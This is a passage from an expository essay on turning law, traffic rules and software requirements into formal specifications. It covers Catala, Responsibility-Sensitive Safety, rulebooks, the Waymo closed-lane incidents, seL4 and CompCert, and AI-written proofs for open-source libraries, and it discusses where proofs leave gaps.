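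"After matching" means after researchers removed differences they considered superficial. In the Australian experiment, they tidied names and corrected the structure of some rules, and in Dhaka, they paired atoms and rules they judged to have the same meaning.

A common method clearly helped people write code in the same way, but it is harder to tell how much it helped them interpret the law in the same way. In both experiments, participants got help with the sections on copyright and infringement and worked alone on the fair dealing exceptions, which depend more on judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the first sections being easier. The monitors in Dhaka may also have steered both groups towards the same answer, since agreement on rules fell from about 97% to 38% once the monitors stopped supervising. One experiment had only three people and the other only two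 groups, so these percentages are imprecise.

Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because two groups with the same training can make the same mistake, and neither experiment had an official encoding to check against. Still, the unsupervised results support Leith on one point. People who had read the same few pages of law agreed on well under half of the rules, even after researchers discounted superficial differences.

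Speed is one reason to use several coders. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, a proficient coder is said to code four or five pages of law a day, with a high rate of burnout. A large statute therefore needs a team, whose members must write rules that are compatible with each other.

### Catala and rules as code

These experiments belong to the *rules as code* movement, whose supporters want governments to publish laws in a form that computers can execute. Governments already turn law into software when they calculate taxes and benefits, and they sometimes get it wrong. Australia's "robodebt" scheme was meant to find people who had received too much welfare. Payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system averaged their income over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed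 benefits, the system would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no income, and demand money back. The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. The software calculated something other than what the law required, even though no vague word was involved.

Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, is an attempt to prevent such errors. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented it in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer go through the legislation together and put the code for each article directly beneath its text, so the lawyer can check the code against the law a few lines at a time.

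The language also follows the way in which statutes are organised. Drafters usually state a general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes in a distant chapter. French family benefits, for example, normally start with the second child, but in the overseas départements they start with the first. In most programming languages, the programmer would have to go back and rewrite the general rule:

benefits are due IF (the family lives overseas AND has at least one child) OR (it lives elsewhere AND has at least two).

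This is correct, but it no longer corresponds to any single article. In Catala, the programmer leaves the general rule unchanged and writes the overseas rule beside its own article, labeled as an exception to the general rule. When the program runs, an exception that applies replaces the general rule. If two exceptions apply and neither outranks the other, the program reports a conflict instead of picking one, and the lawyer has to find out what the law is meant to do.

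When Catala's creators encoded the French family benefits, they found an error in the official implementation. This was a success for formalisation, because that implementation had been in use. They also used a proof assistant to verify the main steps that turn Catala code into an executable program, but the proof cannot establish that the lawyer and programmer read the law correctly. Merigoux later worked on France's housing benefits and, with two co-authors, wrote about the "unnoticed programming choices" in such calculations.

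Language models can now draft encodings much faster than people can, and tax law is a convenient place to test them. In 2025, William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme combined language models with a logic solver and tested the system on SARA, a set of problems based on nine sections of US tax law. The system did far better when it started with a ready-made logical version of the statute and solved examples of similar cases. Tests like this are possible because each taxpayer owes a definite amount. Fair dealing has no comparable set of correct answers, and a model's encoding might match one of the Australian assistants' versions and contradict another's.

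### What formalises well

Calculations are the most promising part of the law to turn into code. Tax rates, benefit amounts and deadlines already have exact values, and officials can test a program on cases they have worked out by hand. Eligibility rules also formalise well when they depend on recorded facts such as age, residence or place of birth. They may have many exceptions, as in the Nationality Act, but a patient translator can usually find them in the text. Robodebt shows that such rules still need checking, though a single worked example with uneven earnings would have revealed the error.

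Reasonableness is much harder to encode. One test in Australian copyright law is whether someone took "reasonable steps" to prevent an infringement, which depends on what those steps would have cost, what others in the trade do and what the person knew. The statute lists some relevant matters but leaves the list open, so a program that treats it as complete misstates the law. Intent is also hard to encode, because the same act can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Copying a chapter for research may be fair dealing, but making an identical copy to sell may not be.

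Drafters often choose a phrase like "reasonable steps" deliberately, because it can cover technologies that did not exist when Parliament passed the law. A precise list would soon be out of date. Replacing the phrase with a number would make the rule easier to encode but would remove the flexibility the drafters wanted.

Programs that encode legislation can leave these terms undefined because a person will interpret them later. In the Nationality Act program, an official decides whether an applicant is of good character, and the applicant can often challenge a wrong decision. An AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour cannot wait for an official to rule on each one. Its designers must define "reasonable" in advance, let another AI system judge it, or restrict the agent to actions that don't raise the question.

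## Formal traffic rules for self-driving cars

Drivers owe other people on the road "reasonable care". A court can decide after an accident whether a driver took it, but the makers of a self-driving car have to decide beforehand what it requires. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a mathematical definition of careful driving called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care, written so that engineers can prove a car complies with it.

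Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because test driving could not give them enough assurance. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, and the researchers wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the car's planning software.

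The definition is meant to meet three goals. It should agree with how people interpret the law, it should not make the car so timid that it blocks traffic, and engineers should be able to verify efficiently that a car complies with it. Proving compliance does not show that the definition agrees with how people interpret the law, which is a matter of validation.

RSS formalises five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they cannot see far, and avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another. Even the first rule took more than one attempt to formalise. The obvious version makes the rear car responsible whenever it hits the car in front, even if the front car rolled backwards down a hill or reversed into a parking space at speed. These exceptions came from thinking about examples,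 and led to a separate definition for cars moving towards each other.

### The minimum following distance

Take two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction. In the worst case that RSS considers, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower needs some time to respond and may be speeding up in the meantime. It then brakes until it stops. The calculation uses these quantities:

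- v and w, the speeds of the follower and the leader
- ρ, the follower's response time
- a, the follower's greatest acceleration during the response
- b, the least braking the follower will apply afterwards
- B, the hardest braking by the leader

During the response, the follower travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily from speed s at rate b needs s²/2b to stop, so the follower travels another (v + aρ)²/2b. The leader travels w²/2B before it stops. The follower needs enough room for the difference:

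d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough because the model assumes the follower brakes less hard than the leader, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both are stationary.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s².

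| | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Follower brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Response distance | 31.50 m | 31.50 m |
| Plus the follower's braking distance | 136.13 m | 90.75 m |
| Minus the leader's braking distance | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Minimum safe distance | 111.38 m | 66.00 m |

A gap of 80 metres is therefore dangerous by the first column and safe by the second, although the same proof covers both cases. When the gap falls below d, the follower may continue for the response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof shows that no collision can happen between one safe moment and the next. It works for any values of b and B, so the values chosen determine which gaps count as safe.

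Engineers cannot choose b freely, because the follower's own brakes must be able to achieve it. If they set it to 6 and a wet road allows only 4, a car that starts 80 metres behind will hit the leader. The value of B is harder to justify because it is an assumption about somebody else's car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the leader brakes harder than B. A leader that runs into a stationary lorry, for example, stops much faster than any brakes could stop it. Engineers could allow for this by making B infinite, which treats every leader as if it were standing still. The follower in the first column would then need almost 168 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, which makes sense, because the choice trades risk against convenience for everyone on the road.

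Ordinary drivers accept more risk than either definition allows. The common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front gives a gap of 60 metres at this speed, which is less than either definition requires.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It proves that cars following the distance rule do not collide along the direction of travel, and extends the proof to compiled code. This is a success for formal methods, but it does not settle which numbers the rule should use. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS also separates assertive driving from aggressive driving, a distinction that depends on what a particular society accepts.

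The need for a proof also affected what RSS requires of drivers. A careful driver who sees a car approaching fast from behind might speed up a little. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered making this a duty in the single-lane case, but it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all nearby cars at once, which takes much more computation and a different proof. Without a duty to speed up, a car can consider each nearby car separately and apply the strictest of the resulting limits.

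### Traffic law in temporal logic

Other researchers started from existing traffic law. Albert Rizaldi, Matthias Althoff and colleagues formalised German rules on overtaking in the proof assistant Isabelle in 2017, so that software could check whether a vehicle had obeyed them. Sebastian Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues formalised motorway rules in 2020 and intersection rules in 2022. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists this work among many similar projects.

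Most of them use *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. This suits driving because many rules concern the order and timing of events. German law, for instance, requires drivers as a rule to leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. A formal version might be:

ALWAYS: IF another car is ahead in the same lane, AND it did not cut in during the last 3 seconds, THEN the gap is at least d.

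Without the second condition, a driver would break the rule whenever another car cut in ahead. The 3-second limit is a choice, since the regulation does not say how quickly a driver must restore the gap. The regulation also does not give a value for d, and calculating one requires assumptions about braking like those in RSS. The words "as a rule" allow for exceptions that the formula omits.

The same German regulation forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason. Anyone formalizing this rule has to choose a threshold for "hard" and list the compelling reasons. If the list includes only the behaviour of the car ahead, a driver who brakes hard for a deer violates the formal rule.

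Maierhofer and colleagues used the German regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions to fill such gaps. Courts sometimes supply a number, as when a German appeal court held in 2008 that a lorry should normally need no more than 45 seconds to overtake another on a motorway. Such rulings make traffic law easier to encode than the British Nationality Act was when it was new. But many terms never receive a number, and a ruling about lorries may not apply to cars.

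Traffic researchers can also test a formal rule on recordings of real drivers, a check that most of the lawyers' projects lacked. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), which calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", does the same for a set of dual-carriageway rules, using a public dataset. Such tests are good at exposing a rule that almost nobody follows, but less good at showing whether the drivers are careless or the formula is stricter than the law. For example, a driver who keeps a two-second gap at 30 m/s is 60 metres behind the car ahead and fails the 66-metre rule, but deciding whether that driver has done anything wrong requires a legal judgement.

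Rules can also conflict with each other. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to find such conflicts by computer. It draws each rule as a diagram of events, then turns the diagram into a *timed automaton*, a simple model of a machine with clocks. It suggests running several of these models side by side to see whether a car can obey all the rules at once. If the rules conflict, someone would still have to decide which one gives way.

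### Rulebooks

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that is too close to stop and can avoid the cyclist only by crossing a solid line. Drivers know that the cyclist matters more than the line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, put such priorities into a specification.

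In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy a crash transfers to their bodies, so that slowing down still lowers the score when the car cannot avoid a collision. The engineers then rank the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

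| Outcome | Collision (ranked higher) | Crossing the line (ranked lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the solid line | 0 | 1 |

Crossing the line does worse on the lower-priority rule but better on the higher-priority one, so the car crosses. Mobileye similarly explains that under RSS, a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid a crash, even if this breaks lane-marking rules, as long as it does not cause another collision.

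Engineers need not rank every pair of rules. When two rules are unranked relative to each other, the planning software may favor either one, whereas Catala would report a conflict. Letting the software choose is reasonable for questions of comfort, but it would be a poor way to settle a safety question that nobody had noticed.

In one of nuTonomy's experiments, the way the rules were ranked changed how the car crashed. The engineers fed the planning software two imaginary vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a crash. With a single rule that scored collisions by their speed, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The engineers then split the rule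 in two and ranked avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding those caused by someone else. The car then stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than in the first plan. Both plans followed their rulebooks exactly, so someone has to decide whether avoiding blame is worth a harder impact. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices alone. They want national and global regulations to settle the main priorities after a public debate.

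Another drawback of strict ranking is that no improvement on a lower rule, however large, can make up for a loss on a higher one. If keeping one metre away from parked vehicles ranks above staying in the lane, a car that could pass at 95 centimetres while staying in its lane will cross the line to gain the other five. Engineers can reduce this problem by combining rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, but then they have to choose the weights.

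The company's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. That is fewer than the 500 or so in MYCIN or the Nationality Act program. However, the count somewhat understates the effort of writing a rulebook, since a single scoring function can be a lot of work, such as one that measures how frightened a cow is.

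Rulebooks do limit the tangled interactions between rules that made XCON hard to maintain. Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can rank two unranked rules, merge equally ranked ones in suitable ways, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference the rulebook already expressed. But the theorem does not cover adding a rule near the top, where a new safety rule usually belongs.

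### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the first incidents in a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated its software in June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. Another car appeared to try to get past police who were holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and California barred Waymo from its freeways starting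 11 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the October and November closures.

These incidents do not show a formal specification failing. Waymo's filing on the spring incidents describes faults in driving software, not a proof based on the wrong rule. It gives two causes, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and failing to recognise the construction zone. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes similar wording about recognition from the November filing. The incidents are still useful for asking what a formal rule would need to contain. A first attempt might be:

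ALWAYS: IF a lane is closed, THEN the car is not in that lane.

The word "closed" causes the first difficulty. If it means that the lane really is closed, the rule forbids what happened, but nobody can prove that a car obeys it without proving that the car recognises every closure. If it means that the car has *detected* a closure, engineers may be able to prove compliance, but a car that fails to notice the cones can drive through the construction zone without breaking the rule. The same problem arises in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* when neural networks stand for human concepts in a formula.

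A more cautious rule could apply whenever the car has some evidence of a closure. Waymo's June update, for example, made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Someone still has to decide what counts as evidence. A row of cones closes a lane even if a car can fit between them, but a single cone may have fallen off a lorry.

The rule also needs exceptions. A police officer may direct traffic into a closed lane, and a car may have to enter one briefly to avoid a crash. The second exception requires ranking some rules above others, and Waymo's filing suggests that its software got the priorities wrong in some cases. If a rulebook ranked avoiding every freeway hazard above staying out of closed lanes, slightly reducing a minor hazard would justify driving among the workers. A better rulebook would have to distinguish an imminent collision from a lesser hazard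 and account for the danger to people behind the cones.

Finally, the rule has to cover a car that is already in the lane. "The car is not in that lane" doesn't specify what the car should do once it has broken the rule. Stopping immediately may block an emergency vehicle, while continuing may endanger workers, so the rule might require the car to slow down and leave the lane at the first safe opening.

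RSS's distance formula would not fill this gap, because a car can keep the required distance from every vehicle ahead while driving the whole length of a closed lane.

A second Waymo recall involved hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Temporal logic can express the response to a stop signal as either of two simple rules. The car can stop *while* it sees the signal, but then it may set off when a passing lorry hides the officer. Or it can stop *until* the officer waves it on, but then it may wait forever if the officer walks away. A workable rule needs a further condition for when the order lapses.

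### What regulators have put into numbers

Some regulators have set numbers of the kind Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for. UN Regulation 157, which has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, sets a minimum following time for each speed. At 60 km/h it is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. The RSS formula gives about 33 metres at that speed with the values from the second column of the example. The regulation's formula for cars that cut in assumes that the automated car starts braking within 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². An engineer can check a car against these requirements without interpreting the word "careful".

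IEEE standard 2846, from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake, but does not set their values. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and leaves the details to a later statement of principles. This informal wording is flexible, like "reasonable steps" in copyright law, but manufacturers cannot prove compliance with it as it stands.

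California's new regulations avoid the problem of defining danger for some emergencies. According to The Robot Report, local emergency officials can send manufacturers an electronic boundary around an incident. Driverless cars must stay out of the area, and any already inside must leave. The officials judge what is dangerous, and the car only has to check whether it is inside the boundary. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences divides the work in a similar way. Road authorities could publish planned lane closures in the same way, and Waymo's June changes already included better identification of planned construction zones. This should work well when the map is accurate, but if a crew closes a different lane from the one it announced, the car will have to recognise the cones.

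## Verified software and what its proofs cover

Software should be one of the easiest subjects for formal specification. An operating system's specification refers to memory, files and running programs, which already have exact descriptions inside the computer, whereas a driverless car's specification has to refer to cones and police officers, which the car may fail to recognise. The record of verified software shows which faults remain after a proof.

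### The layers of seL4

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which memory and when each program runs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, announced in 2009 that they had proved its roughly 8,700 lines of C correct. They used the proof assistant Isabelle and described the kernel at three levels of detail:

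- The *abstract specification* describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
- The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code is the kernel itself.

The proof establishes *refinement*, meaning that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and the abstract specification allows everything the executable one allows. To show that the kernel has some property, it is therefore often enough to prove it about the short abstract specification, because the result carries over to the code.

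The team later showed that the compiled machine code matches the C. It also proved that the kernel stops a program from changing or reading data that it has no permission to use. Those proofs don't cover whether the permissions themselves are right. If an engineer mistakenly gives a music player access to the password store, the kernel will allow that access.

The abstract specification also leaves some questions open. In 2009, it allowed the kernel to choose any ready program to run next or to let the processor idle. A kernel that idled forever would satisfy this rule, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. To rule out such a kernel, a reader had to consult the longer executable specification, which contained the actual scheduling rule.

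Proving seL4 correct took far more labour than specifying it. The team reported about four person-months for the abstract specification and two person-years for the prototype. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of C. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 needed "years of expert work on specification before a single proof mattered", which is true only if designing the prototype counts as specification.

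While proving that the executable specification refined the abstract one, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Around half of the changes corrected errors in the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Attempting the proof was a good way to find places where the two specifications disagreed, but it could not reveal a mistake they shared.

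Klein and colleagues stated that their 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the compiler, several hundred lines of assembly code, the kernel's startup code, and the hardware, including its memory caches. The later work on machine code removed the assumption about the compiler but not the one about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many processors read memory the hardware was supposed to protect. The proof about reading data also leaves out timing, so it does not rule out a program that infers a secret from how long another program takes.

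### Bugs that testers found in verified systems

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues began releasing in the 2000s, comes with a proof that the processor instructions it produces behave as the source code requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's proofs take up eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The requirement that a compiler preserve a program's meaning is easy to state, but the theorem also needs formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, both of which people had to write.

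In a 2011 paper, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. Each program had only one correct result, so any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. The method found more than 325 bugs, many of them in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

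CompCert had a few bugs too. Six came from its front end, which the proof did not then cover. One of these made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal definition of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction can hold numbers only down to −32,768. The definition did not include that limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler, which runs next, rejected it.

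Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end, and Yang's group then spent about six years of processor time testing a development version of CompCert and found no wrong results. The other compilers had many bugs in their middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster, but CompCert had none there. This is about as strong as evidence for verification gets, because the testers used the same method on verified and unverified compilers and tried to break both.

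Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it:

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about unverified code, the network or the disk | 11 | The network delivers a message twice, although the proof assumed it would not |
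| The specification | 3 | A server carries out one request twice, because no clause forbids it |
| The verification tools | 2 | A faulty program passes |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Only three of the 16 bugs were specification bugs in the narrow sense, but specification accounts for 14 if it includes the formal assumptions people write about the world, such as that the network never repeats a message. The case that specification is the main weakness therefore seems to depend on the broader definition. In guaranteed safe AI, such assumptions would belong to the world model. Engineers can test an assumption about a network far more easily than one about how people will use a chatbot's advice.

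The same pattern appears in a more recent case, a compression program written in Lean. It came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that used Claude and ran the program 105 million times. The tester found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the software that every Lean program depends on.

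The decompression theorem is also weaker than it sounds. A program that leaves every file unchanged, both when compressing and when decompressing, satisfies it.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running it on enormous numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing has found thousands of bugs, but GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* warns that serious ones remain even in projects that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years.

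To fuzz a library, a developer writes a small test program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. Anthropic and Theorem's idea was to keep this test program and change the claim about it. Fuzzing shows that the test ran without trouble on the inputs someone tried. The formal specification has the same content with a different first line:

for every input x under 64 MB, the test program run on x exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

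The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 test programs, since some libraries have several.

The test for cJSON, a small library that reads JSON data, shows what such a specification contains. The test uses the first four bytes of the input as switches for four options. It stops unless each switch is a 0 or a 1 and the input ends with a zero byte. Otherwise it uses cJSON to read the rest, prints the result as text, and frees the memory. A proof about this test covers every input that passes those checks, including every combination of the four options, but not functions that the test never calls.

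The test also doesn't check that cJSON reads a document correctly. A version that read every number as zero could pass. A version that rejected every document as invalid could also pass, because the test simply stops when cJSON reports an error. Developers can make the test check more by adding an *assertion*, a condition that must hold when the program reaches it. If the test asserted that printing a document and reading it again gives the same data, the same specification would require that too, but the version that rejects every document would still pass.

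OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, 900 times the length of seL4's proof. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Much of the difference from seL4 comes from working on machine code, where a line of C becomes several instructions. Rocq checks the lines, so nobody has to read them.

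In the process, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One error was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take over a program, so finding and fixing these errors improves security regardless of what the proofs leave out.

The stated limits resemble seL4's. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux environment around the program. They do not cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at runtime, or hardware faults. RISC-V is also much less common than x86, which most servers and PCs use. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what is probably the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program, including its standard C library.

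### Where the requirement comes from

"Does not crash" is a requirement for almost any program, and engineers can define it once, in terms of the processor and its memory, and use it for thousands of libraries. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck doesn't arise, because no one needs to interview the users of a library like cJSON to learn that they don't want it to crash. These proofs support Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that properties that are easy to specify would bring large early gains.

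Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the specification that two engineers published for the format in 1996. Some of the specification's rules are nearly formal already, such as the requirement that the first two bytes of a file, read as a single number, be a multiple of 31. Files often begin with the bytes 120 and 156, which give 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, or 31 × 996. Translating this rule takes care but no elicitation, because the engineers settled it when they wrote the specification. They left the programmer to decide, among other things, how much smaller a file should get. The format allows blocks of uncompressed data, so a program that never shrinks anything can conform.

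Many programs have no precise specification. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, and that in practice "Python" means whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. They had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean, test each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove properties of the translations. A second agent reviewed each function and had accepted 4,071 by November 2026, covering 16% of CPython.

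Here, as Rozier warned, the code has become the specification. Yet the work produced 418 bug reports. About 55 concerned ordinary Python code that could crash CPython or corrupt its memory, which would be a bug in any program. For the others, someone had to decide that CPython's behavior differed from how Python should behave.

Anthropic and Theorem met the same difficulty. Claude wrote a small Python interpreter with a proof that it follows a formal account of CPython's behaviour, and the team then compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95% of the programs and differed on about 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The team needed this comparison because nobody had written a definition of CPython's behaviour against which the formal account could be proved correct.

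"Does what its users want" has no universal definition and no document specifies it, so someone has to ask the users, settle their disagreements and judge what they would say about situations they have not considered.

| Requirement | What it takes to specify it | A useless program that still complies |
|---|---|---|
| Never crashes | A model of the processor, reusable for every program | A JSON reader that rejects every document |
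| Conforms to a published format | A document and a careful translator | A compressor that never shrinks a file |
| Does what users want | People, and judgement about what they mean | None, if anyone can write it down |

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Much of what users want is so obvious that no one writes it down. Suppose a file-sharing service lets people keep opening a folder after its owner has revoked their access. The service doesn't crash, misuse memory or break any published standard, but everyone would call this a bug.

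Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) studies such cases. It defines a *logic bug* as software behaviour that violates the implicit rules for how the software should work. An *oracle* is a way of telling whether a program's behaviour is wrong. A crash is an oracle for memory errors in any program, but no oracle works for logic bugs in every program, so automated tools rarely detect them.

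Researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, first on known bugs and then on current software, and the simplest methods worked best. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists their findings in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (an open design for a security component in chips), and eBPF (which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel). Experts had reviewed this software many times, so the models were noticing violations of unwritten rules that people had missed.

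This weakens the comparison with expert systems. MYCIN had only the rules its builders got from specialists, whereas a language model can infer many unwritten rules from the code, its comments and the text the model was trained on.

Finding bugs requires less of a model than writing a specification. To report a bug, the model needs only one rule and one violation, and the software's maintainers can judge whether it is a bug. A specification for a guarantee must include every rule that matters, even those that no existing code has broken. Finding some unwritten rules does not show that the model has found them all.

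### Has the bottleneck moved?

In 2026 several companies that work on software correctness argued about what remains difficult now that AI can write proofs. Tolmach and Klaus, of Runtime Verification, say that the bottleneck "has moved to specification, modeling, and choosing the right abstractions". Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the important property is memory safety, the order in which items leave the queue, or a guarantee that at least one part of the program can always make progress. They also have to decide whether to model the computer running out of memory.

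Galois, which also sells formal-methods work, instead describes constructing proofs as the most difficult and time-consuming part of verification in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. It concludes that AI will make the whole process faster, cheaper and easier for non-experts.

Runtime Verification and Galois each have a commercial interest in their position. Customers still need Runtime Verification's experts if specification is the hard part, and more customers should want what Galois offers if verification is about to become cheap. Their examples can still be judged separately from those interests, and they fit different requirements. For crash freedom, proof was nearly all the work, so Galois is right that automating it changes what people can afford. For the queue, AI can do the proof, but the choices about what to specify remain.

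Raft is a method for keeping copies of the same data on several servers. Researchers proved it correct years ago, but Antithesis, which sells software testing, kept finding bugs in the programs that use it, because programmers had changed or extended the method. The company's *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes an attempt to verify what two of these programs, from etcd and HashiCorp, do.

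The team had Claude read the code and write a model of each program in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. The team then repeated three checks:

1. A model checker searched for states that broke a safety property.
2. Antithesis ran the real software and checked that the model allowed everything it did.
3. Claude tried to prove that the model always had the safety properties.

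Each check exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. The team patched the bugs and refined the models until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched. The theorems therefore hold for the patched designs, and only for the features in the models. The evidence that the models match the software comes from testing, so a mismatch that no test triggered would go unnoticed.

People still chose the features to include and the scenarios to check, and reviewed the safety properties by hand. The review was manageable because the properties are short and came from the original Raft paper. One is that the servers never elect two leaders for the same term. A published document removed most of the difficulty of specifying, as RFC 1950 did for zlib, and the harder job was connecting the model to the code. Tolmach and Klaus report that another team asked Claude for a model of etcd's program and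 got essentially the textbook version of Raft. Without a connection to the code, the model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Language models make many such errors when they write specifications.

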